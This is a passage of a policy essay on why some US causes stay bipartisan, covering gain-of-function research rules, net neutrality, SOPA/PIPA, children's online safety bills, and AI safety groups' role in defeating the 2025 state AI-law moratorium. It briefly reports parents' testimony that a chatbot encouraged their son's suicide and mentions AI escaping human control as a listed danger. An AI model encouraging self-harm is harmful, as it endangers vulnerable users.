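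The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no further action on the *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* after that vote (AIP, 2025). By then Trump had acted without Congress. On 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden rules were due to take effect, he ordered officials to replace them and to suspend federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist and one of the fiercest critics of such research, called the order a "major step", though others were disappointed that it did not immediately impose a permanent ban, according to Reason (2025). Some scientists thought the wording was so broad that it might stop safe and useful studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

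In 2025 Trump had also made Jay Bhattacharya director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Bhattacharya, a health economist known for opposing lockdowns, had sat on Biosafety Now's board and written in favour of Paul's bill. Few single-issue groups have had a board member reach such a senior post, and he owed it to one party.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released that July, bars federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror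 images of life's normal molecules. If an experiment might have such results but is not likely to, an independent panel must review it first. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, praised the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), especially the panel for doubtful cases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch was less pleased with it than he had been with Biden's rules. He said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies applied it (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules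 On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). These disagreements are still mostly about drafting and do not closely follow party lines.

The argument about Covid does divide the parties. On 29 July 2026, the day after the NIH announced the policy, Fauci appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee and declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to the Associated Press' *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Joe Biden had preemptively pardoned him in January 2025. Several Democrats have voted for a review board without saying anything about Fauci, but that is harder when Paul leads both the campaign for the board and the investigation of Fauci.

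The policy covers only federally funded research and institutions that take federal money, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work in the United States would need a new law. The next president could withdraw the policy as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. Paul's bill would make the review board permanent, but it too covers only federal money, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January unless the House and Senate pass it first. Paul will also lose his chairmanship to a Democrat in January, and Peters, his main Democratic partner, is retiring.

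## Why did net neutrality turn partisan when other internet causes did not?

Soon after the left–right alliance against cloning broke up, a much larger one formed around the internet, and this one won its first fight. Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should treat all lawful websites and apps alike, without blocking them, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. Its supporters want the federal government to make it a binding rule.

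A similar rule had long required telephone companies to carry everybody's calls. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped applying that duty to their high-speed internet lines. That October Edward Whitacre, who ran the phone company SBC, complained in an interview that firms like Google wanted to "use my pipes free" and said he would not let them. According to Hart's *The Net Neutrality Debate in the United States* (2011), the danger had seemed theoretical until then. The following spring the phone companies asked Congress for a bill that would let them sell television without negotiating with every town. Campaigners wanted to add net neutrality to the bill or, failing that, to stop it.

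### Gun owners, evangelicals and MoveOn

Free Press, a group that campaigns against concentrated media ownership, launched the SavetheInternet.com coalition on 24 April 2006. Its *Strange Bedfellows Unite to Save the Internet* (2006) lists charter members including MoveOn, Common Cause and several consumer groups, as well as two from the right: the blogger Glenn Reynolds and Gun Owners of America, which takes a harder line than the National Rifle Association. By mid-June more than 750 groups had joined, including the Christian Coalition, the National Religious Broadcasters and the ACLU, according to Free Press' *Senators and Strange Bedfellows Come Together to Save the Internet* (2006).

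MoveOn and the Christian Coalition had never worked together before they campaigned for net neutrality. Loeb traces their partnership in *How the Christian Coalition and MoveOn Helped Save the Internet Together* to Joseph McCormick, a former Republican candidate for Congress who had grown sick of partisan fighting and organised retreats for leaders of opposing groups. Joan Blades, a co-founder of MoveOn, sponsored one in December 2005 with Roberta Combs, the president of the Christian Coalition. Some months later, Blades sat next to Combs's daughter Michele, the Christian Coalition's communications director, at breakfast. Michele was going through a divorce, and Blades had written a book on shared custody. They became friends, and when Blades suggested a joint campaign on net neutrality, Michele quickly got the Christian Coalition to agree. The two groups bought an advertisement in the New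 York Times and delivered a million petitions and letters to the Senate with Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, and Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat.

Each ally feared something different. Roberta Combs asked what would stop a cable company whose directors supported abortion rights from slowing down anti-abortion websites. Gun Owners of America thought phone companies might build political bias into the network. Craig Fields, the group's director of internet operations, also made a free-market argument in *What the Misguided Have Missed Regarding Network Neutrality*. He wrote that as long as the government set the rules for a handful of companies, those rules had to stop the companies from shutting out innovators. MoveOn did most of its organising online, so a slow website would have hurt its work. Google and Amazon did not want to pay phone companies to deliver their content.

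In June 2006 the House passed the phone companies' bill by 321 to 101, without net neutrality rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee, Snowe's amendment to add them failed on an 11 to 11 tie. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said he would hold up the bill, and it died when that Congress ended. The phone companies and their trade association had spent more than $50 million on lobbying over two years. The coalition had spent $250,000 on publicity, according to Technology Liberation Front (2007), a blog that opposes regulation of the internet.

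Loeb thinks the open internet might have vanished without the friendship between Blades and Michele Combs. Their partnership attracted attention, but the committee vote gives little sign that it moved Republicans. All ten Democrats supported Snowe's amendment, and she was the only Republican who did. The Christian Coalition was also a weaker messenger than it had been in the 1990s, when it was powerful in Republican politics. By 2006 it was short of money and some of its state chapters were leaving.

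### Conservatives organise against it

Supporters of net neutrality disagreed about what their campaign had won. At a Free Press conference in Memphis in January 2007, the blogger Matt Stoller said the campaign had convinced Americans that "the government should regulate something". Adam Green of MoveOn wanted to present it as a defence of the free market. The speakers included Jane Fonda and Jesse Jackson, and Robert McChesney, who had founded Free Press, described it as both nonpartisan and progressive. A conservative reading about the conference would have had good reason to believe Stoller's account of the campaign.

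Christianity Today reported that twelve conservative groups began lobbying against net neutrality in March 2008. David Keene, whose support for prison reform had persuaded other conservatives to consider it, signed their letter. The signers wrote that internet companies needed to manage their networks to keep pornographers and paedophiles away from customers. This gave religious conservatives their own reason to oppose the rules, and it came from people they trusted. The Christian Coalition continued to support net neutrality, listing it second on its legislative agenda that year and arguing that its supporters could not afford the "fast track".

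Barack Obama had promised net neutrality rules as a candidate, and in 2009 his FCC began to write them. That October the broadcaster Glenn Beck told his audience that the plan was a Marxist takeover of the internet. Writing for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, Hananoki and Holden pointed out in *Beck through the looking glass* (2009) that the Christian Coalition and Gun Owners of America had also supported net neutrality. In April 2010 leaders of 30 conservative groups asked Congress to oppose the rules, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Net Neutrality* (2010). In August more than 150 organisations, bloggers and state lawmakers wrote to the FCC to object to internet regulation, according to the Daily Torch's *Conservative organizations call out the FCC on internet regulation* (2010).

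Gun Owners of America left the coalition the same year, after criticism from the conservative blog RedState. According to The Hill's *Net-neutrality group challenged by ties to MoveOn.Org, ACORN*, RedState had called Save the Internet a "neo-Marxist" think tank and asked why a gun group belonged to a coalition with the ACLU, MoveOn, the service employees' union and ACORN, a network of community organisers that Republicans had spent two years attacking. Erich Pratt, the gun group's spokesman, said it had joined in 2006 because it feared that AOL and other companies might block material supporting gun rights. Since then, he said, the issue had become "one of government control of the Internet".

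Pratt's explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the coalition had wanted government rules from the beginning. The conservative site Hot Air made this point in *Gun rights group leaves Net Neutrality coalition*, and suggested that the group felt safer after two Supreme Court rulings in favour of gun owners. The coalition's partners were not new either, since MoveOn and the ACLU had been members since 2006. But the rules would now come from an FCC run by Democrats, and the midterm elections were approaching. Tim Karr, the coalition's campaign director, blamed the elections. The Hill also reported that 35 Tea Party groups had come out against net neutrality, and a gun lobby that wanted to keep its members would have found it hard to ignore them. The Christian Coalition and the Parents Television Council stayed in the coalition.

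### Three votes to two

The FCC has five members, and by law no more than three can be from one party. In December 2010 its three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt modest rules. A court struck most of them down in January 2014, because the FCC had imposed telephone-style duties on companies it did not classify as telephone-style services. Tom Wheeler, the Democratic chairman, then proposed weaker rules that might have allowed paid fast lanes. On 15 July, the first deadline for comments, so many people wrote in that the agency's servers crashed, according to the campaign's timeline, *Save the Internet*.

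On 10 November 2014, six days after Republicans won the Senate, Obama called for "the strongest possible rules" and asked the FCC to classify internet providers with telephone companies. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet" the same day. Other Republicans accused Obama of pressuring an independent agency, and a Senate committee spent two years investigating, which Bode recalls with some scorn in *net neutrality*, on the technology site Techdirt. In February 2015 the FCC voted 3 to 2 to do as Obama had asked. It repealed the rules by the same margin in December 2017, under a Republican majority, and restored them by the same margin in April 2024, under a Democratic one.

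Obama's statement came too late to be the main reason net neutrality turned partisan. The FCC had already split by party in 2010, and in November 2011 the Senate voted 52 to 46, also along party lines, against overturning the first rules. Frances Lee found in Senate votes that a president's stand tends to divide the parties. Obama's gave Republicans a party cue and a memorable insult, and it probably made crossing over more embarrassing for the few who might have done so.

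Few Republicans in Congress supported net neutrality, even when the coalition was broadest. The 2006 figures below come from Hart, and the later ones from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97* and *House Vote 167*. Independents who caucused with the Democrats count as Democrats.

| Vote on net neutrality rules | Republicans | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 2006 | 11 for, 211 against | 141 for, 58 against | Failed, 152 to 269 |
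| Senate committee, June 2006 | 1 for, 11 against | 10 for, none against | Failed, 11 to 11 |
| Senate, May 2018 | 3 for, 47 against | 49 for, none against | Passed, 52 to 47 |
| House, April 2019 | 1 for, 190 against | 231 for, none against | Passed, 232 to 190 |

In the House, Republican support fell from 5% of those voting to less than 1%. The larger change was among Democrats. In 2006 more than a quarter of them voted against the rules, and some represented districts where people wanted cheaper cable television, which the phone companies' bill was supposed to bring. By 2018 no Democrat in either chamber voted no. Some of the early Republican support had little to do with the internet. Six Republicans helped pass a separate net neutrality bill in the House Judiciary Committee in 2006, but Hart notes that the committee was also protecting its jurisdiction from a rival committee.

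Republican voters disagreed with their representatives on net neutrality. Free Press' *House Passes Save the Internet Act* (2019) cites national polls in which more than 80% of voters in each party supported the rules. Free Press was campaigning for the bill, but the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation got a similar result in 2018: 82% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats opposed the repeal after reading arguments from both sides. Few voters read both sides' arguments outside a survey, and few Republican members had reason to think anyone would vote them out over internet rules. Reagan could likewise safely oppose the nuclear freeze, which had similar support in the polls.

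Neither of the later votes restored the rules. The Republican House never took up the 2018 resolution. In 2019 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said the House bill would be dead on arrival, and White House officials recommended a veto, according to Eggerton (2019).

By 2018, Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about whether a company should be able to block a website than about how much power a federal agency should have over the company. Since 2015, John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had offered to ban blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes by law if the FCC gave up its telephone-style powers. Democrats objected that the agency would then be unable to deal with new abuses. Republicans said that Democrats preferred the argument to a solution. Thune, who had tried to bring up his own draft law instead, called the 2018 Senate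 vote "about politics, not protecting net neutrality" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Senate Democrats’ Objection to Bipartisan Net Neutrality Legislation*. Susan Collins, one of the three Republicans who voted yes, said she wanted rules against favouring some content over other content, according to the Benton Institute's *An Historic Vote for Net Neutrality in the Senate*.

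The trade Thune offered looks better now than it did then, although Republican leaders might never have passed it. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the 2024 rules, as Michigan Public's *Net neutrality is struck, ending a long battle to regulate ISPs* (2025) reported. The judges relied on *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous June that requires courts to interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and concluded that the FCC had misread the Communications Act, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*. Advocates decided not to appeal further. One lawyer quoted in Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025) called the chance of a Supreme Court hearing "pretty slim".

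The campaign won net neutrality rules at the FCC in 2010, 2015 and 2024, each time with the votes of three Democrats. The FCC can no longer adopt such rules unless the Supreme Court changes its position. A new national rule would need an act of Congress, which would take the support of 60 senators and a president willing to sign it.

States can still pass their own net neutrality laws, and California, Washington, Oregon and Vermont are among those that have, according to Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What’s Next for Broadband Oversight?*. The Trump administration has used grant money against these laws. States that accept grants under the 2021 infrastructure law for rural and other missing connections must agree not to enforce net neutrality rules against the companies that receive the money. Keith (2026) reports in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*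 that the restriction can apply even outside the areas the grants pay for. California was the last state to accept. In November 2026 it took $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people and said it would challenge the condition, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*.

### The day Wikipedia went dark

Soon after the FCC issued its first rules, many of the same people fought over internet policy again, and this time the right did not leave. In 2011 Congress considered two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. They would have let the government obtain court orders against foreign websites that dealt in pirated films and music. Internet providers would have had to block those sites, search engines to remove links to them, and payment companies to stop serving them. Critics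 said the same powers could be used to censor lawful speech.

SOPA and PIPA had support from both parties. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, sponsored SOPA, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, sponsored PIPA, which a Senate committee had approved unanimously. Film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO backed both bills.

The opposition was just as mixed. It included Wyden and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, as well as the Republicans Darrell Issa and Rand Paul. MoveOn campaigned against the bills, and so did RedState, the blog that a year earlier had criticised Gun Owners of America for associating with MoveOn. RedState's editor, Erick Erickson, promised to do everything he could to defeat Republicans who supported SOPA, beginning with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whom he otherwise admired.

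On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia closed for 24 hours and asked its readers to contact Congress. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected about seven million signatures. By one widely quoted count, lawmakers' declared positions changed like this:

| | Supported the bills | Opposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blackout | 80 | 31 |
| The day after | 65 | 101 |

Opposition in Congress more than tripled in a day. The supporters' total fell by only 15, so most of the new opponents had not previously taken a public position. Even then, more than two-thirds of Congress had declared no position. Of the 13 senators who came out against PIPA on the day of the blackout, 11 were Republicans, according to a count by the technology site Ars Technica at the time. On 20 January Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, called off the Senate vote, and neither SOPA nor PIPA was revived.

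### Children online

The campaign to protect children online is a closer match for net neutrality than campaigns to stop a bill, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Like net neutrality supporters, its backers want new rules that large companies dislike. Blackburn, by then a senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, after a former Facebook employee released internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

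The bill's main provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and sexual exploitation. Users could also switch off features such as endless scrolling. Parents who had lost children became the bill's best-known advocates, including Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut, whose daughter Selena died in 2021 at age 11. The parents come from across the political spectrum, according to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026), and many had never been involved in politics.

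On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA, combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 to 3. Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, voted against it. Critics objected for different reasons. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups on the left feared that officials would treat material about gay and transgender people as harmful, and Blackburn's remarks had encouraged that fear. In February 2024 the sponsors addressed part of this concern by removing state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care. Several LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, but the ACLU did not. Paul argued that companies would remove lawful speech, including conservative speech, to avoid lawsuits.

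In the House, Republican leaders did more than the left to stop the bill. A committee approved a weaker version in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson said it still threatened free speech and never gave it a floor vote. Technology companies were lobbying hard at the time.

The House passed a version of KOSA on 29 June 2026, as part of a package of 14 bills. It was the first version to get through the chamber, according to Straight Arrow News' *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. Republicans voted 162 to 32 in favor and Democrats 104 to 85, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, explains that the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat reached that result by agreeing to let stricter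 state laws stand and leaving out the duty of care. Platforms would need only "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms. Blumenthal called the package "dead in the Senate".

The Senate's version, which includes the duty of care, passed its committee by voice vote on 5 August, according to Campbell (2026), *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Paul objected. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass the Senate bill, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Many of them had just negotiated a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worth up to about $17 billion if a court approves it. But Congress had enacted no law on children's online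 safety in 2026 as of the National Law Review's review of the year, *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*. The bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the two chambers agree first.

The Take It Down Act, a narrower bill, passed in less than a year. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate after boys in Texas and New Jersey had made fake nude pictures of girls at their schools. The girls, some as young as 14, lobbied Congress.

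The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 to 2, with two Republicans opposed. Digital rights groups warned that people would file false complaints to get lawful material taken down, and that platforms would not have time to check them. Trump lent weight to the first concern when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was. He signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up systems for removing images.

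### Testing the explanations

The three causes that kept both parties had little in common except that they were not net neutrality:

| | Net neutrality | 2012 blackout | Kids Online Safety Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ask | New rules for internet providers | Stop two bills | New duties for platforms | Ban and remove certain images |
| Length of the fight | Since 2006 | About three months | Since 2022 | Eleven months |
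| Victims people could name | Very few | None | Children who died | Teenage girls |
| The White House | Obama for, Trump against | Obama's aides against parts of the bills | Biden for, Trump's aides bargaining over it | Trump for |
| Outcome | Rules made and undone | Bills dropped | Not yet law | Law |

The length of the fight doesn't explain why net neutrality split Congress by party. Republicans in Congress voted against it by 211 to 11 in its first year, so there was no early agreement to lose. The blackout and the Take It Down Act were over before opponents could turn them into party issues, but KOSA has been in Congress for nearly five years without losing either party. Time did matter outside Congress, where conservative activists had four years to lobby Gun Owners of America.

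One possible explanation is that a campaign can hold both parties more easily when it tries to block a bill than when it asks for a new rule. This fits the SOPA blackout well, since conservatives could oppose the bill as government interference and liberals as censorship without agreeing on a replacement. It also explains a good deal about net neutrality. The coalition's one clear victory in Congress was stopping the phone companies' bill in 2006, and the alliance shrank once an Obama appointee began to write rules. But asking for new rules cannot be enough to divide the parties, because the other two campaigns asked for them and kept support from both.

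**Sympathetic victims.** Both of those campaigns had victims whom members of either party could meet in their offices. Net neutrality's best examples were a North Carolina phone company blocking an internet calling service in 2005, Verizon refusing to carry text messages from an abortion-rights group, and AT&T silencing a rock singer's criticism of President Bush. Few Republicans were likely to be troubled by the last two. The US Internet Industry Association called net neutrality "a solution in search of a problem", and the slogan caught on. After the repeal took effect in 2018, most people noticed no difference. Opponents of net neutrality took this as proof that the rules were unnecessary, while supporters credited state laws and the companies' caution. Sympathetic victims seem to make it politically risky for either party to oppose a bill outright, though they do not guarantee that it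 becomes law, as KOSA's record shows.

Presidential silence cannot explain why the other three causes stayed bipartisan, because the White House took a position on all of them. Four days before the blackout, Obama's aides said the administration would not support parts of the piracy bills, and Republican senators abandoned the bills anyway. Joe Biden urged Congress to pass KOSA on the day the Senate passed it with the votes of nearly every Republican. Trump and his wife campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and no House Democrat voted against it. The president's opponents already wanted KOSA and the Take It Down Act, as they had the First Step Act.

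A White House can still endanger a bipartisan bill by tying it to something else. In June 2026, Trump's officials offered to support KOSA in exchange for a federal law blocking state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free speech groups objected, and the deal would have required some of KOSA's Democratic supporters to accept a law they opposed.

Net neutrality differs from the other causes mainly in the kind of rule it became. The campaign eventually asked a federal agency to regulate private companies as it had regulated the telephone monopoly, and the parties had been arguing about that kind of regulation since long before the internet. The Take It Down Act forbids something that almost everybody condemns and leaves officials little to decide. KOSA falls between the two. The Federal Trade Commission would have to judge whether a platform had taken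 reasonable care, and both liberals and conservatives worry about how the other side's appointees would use that power. These worries have so far divided each party internally, which has kept the bill bipartisan but also stopped it from passing.

Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since the Take It Down Act had nearly all the advantages at once. They suggest, though, that the form of a demand matters more than the range of groups that support it. Gun Owners of America and the Christian Coalition gave net neutrality a broader list of supporters than the piracy fight had at its start, but they brought it only eleven Republican votes in the House.

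## How have groups worried about AI reached both parties?

Groups worried about AI have recruited allies at least as varied as those of the net neutrality coalition. Like that coalition, they won their clearest victory in Congress by blocking a proposal. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. Opposition from the left could not have achieved that alone, so much depended on allies who could talk to Republicans.

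### Who they are

Encode began on the left. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, aged 15, after joining a campaign in California against a plan to let an algorithm set bail terms. Critics called the system racially biased, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising': Youth activists bring digital rights to forefront*. Encode now describes itself as "pro-human pro-AI" and lists bioweapons, harm to children, lost liberty and AI that escapes human control as dangers, so people of most political outlooks can share at least one of its concerns. Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for a podcast in 2026, describes an alliance of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

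Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recruited from both parties from the start. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its advisers include Stewart Baker, who served in George W. Bush's Department of Homeland Security, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. ARI's single issue is AI, but it works on present harms and national security as well as future dangers. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend promised to take money from individuals and not from the industry. That addresses suspicion of industry influence, but Trump officials have been more interested in which individuals pay for AI safety work.

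In 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI ran separate advertisements for left and right. Its chief executive, the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, comes from the right. In May 2026 he, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter that Humans First had organised. They compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation and asked Trump to require government approval before companies release the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The leader of a group that addresses both parties can join a campaign on one side like this, but Democrats may then doubt that the group is neutral.

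Several other groups work with both parties. Humanity Forward, which Andrew Yang founded after his run for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, campaigned for cash payments to households before it took up AI. The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress. The Future of Life Institute mostly gathers signatures and allies, and PauseAI organises volunteers and protests. The Center for AI Policy lobbied both parties for a licensing law, but it ran out of money in 2025 and closed.

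Religious conservatives have their own reasons to worry about AI. Steinhauser told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers asked the White House for caution, but also wrote that they did not want to slow the AI revolution. One pastor who signed was worried about AI's effect on sermons and critical thinking. Joe Allen, the writer who later left Humans First, said it was blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. A campaign to pause AI could count on Allen's support, but probably not the ministers'.

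Child-safety groups bring witnesses who can describe a harm that has already happened. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their son Adam, who had killed himself at 16 after, they said, a chatbot encouraged him. Parents who campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act can also describe harm that has already happened.

### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. House Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House in May 2025 by one vote. Few people had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about it.

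In June, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to funding to fit the limits of budget reconciliation. States that took a share of a new $500 million broadband fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put $42 billion of earlier broadband grants at risk.

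The opponents included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, as Cantwell's office noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. They had very different reasons:

- **Governors** objected to losing power. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led their letter, had signed three AI laws that year, including one on sexual images of children, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*.
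- **State legislators** had new laws to protect. Angela Paxton, a Texas Republican, pointed out that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years.
- **Conservative media figures** feared censorship. The activist Mike Davis warned that AI companies could ignore Florida and Texas laws against silencing conservatives, in one of the Republican objections that the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog group, collected.
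- **Musicians** wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to imitate singers' voices without consent.
- **Child-safety and consumer groups** were worried about chatbots, fake sexual images and fraud.

Encode, ARI and two youth and children's groups headed a list of more than 130 organisations that asked senators to remove the moratorium provision. The list included the NAACP and Greenpeace USA, as well as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Center for Family and Human Rights, which both oppose abortion. The moratorium's breadth helped create this coalition, because a group had reason to join if it wanted to keep or pass even one state law, and the groups did not need to agree on a single rule for AI.

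### One weekend in June

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or voice, according to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Blackburn also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, which was before Cruz's committee.

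Under the exceptions, a state law would escape the moratorium only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Laws written specifically about AI burden it by design, so a company could have challenged almost any of them in court. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis that Sunday night showing that the exceptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and Davis called Blackburn's office, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

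That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal, less than 24 hours after making it. She joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision, and early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 to 1. Blackburn told colleagues that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on AI and privacy, but that states had.

The legal analysis and the calls came within a day of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The analysis gave her a reason to change her mind that was consistent with her earlier public statements. Bannon and Davis could turn voters she needed against her if she stayed in the deal. Davis also says he texted Trump and urged him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). White House officials had supported the moratorium, but Trump said little about it in public, so Republicans could oppose it without openly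 defying him.

### Why 99 votes overstated the agreement

Cruz voted to strike his own provision. By then he had lost, and voting to keep it would have achieved nothing. The only no vote came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was voting against every amendment on principle, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a commentary written soon after the vote.

The real margin was much smaller. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted to strike the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, and Susan Collins cosponsored the amendment with Blackburn. If Republican leaders had kept Blackburn and won back just one of the other four, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 vote. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that at about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't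 there". A senator who had wanted the moratorium could then vote against it without affecting the outcome.

The vote also made agreement about the dangers of AI look broader than it was. Transformer credits Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the result, but calls it a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium as long as she thought it spared laws on children and musicians. Transformer's editor thought a moratorium aimed only at laws like SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would probably have passed.

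Nobody can test that bet, but most of the governors' and child-safety groups' arguments would not have applied to such a moratorium. The AI safety groups contributed legal analysis and organisation to a coalition whose votes came from people with other worries. They can do the same again when another law threatens the whole coalition, but their allies have less reason to support a bill about extinction.

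### From the defence bill to the executive order

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, said the same week that he would find another way to override state laws. In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. This time Trump publicly demanded it. Governors Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida still objected, according to Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. Congress left preemption out. Republicans usually follow a president of their own party, but these governors were defending their own powers and did not depend on party leaders in Congress for committee seats.

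Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and threatened to withhold those states' broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone. That promise was meant to answer the argument that had most swayed Blackburn. DeSantis replied that an executive order could not block states.

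The order could not repeal any law, but the administration had other ways to press states. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the result is weak evidence of how many voters based their choice on AI.

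Colorado, which Democrats control, also retreated. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

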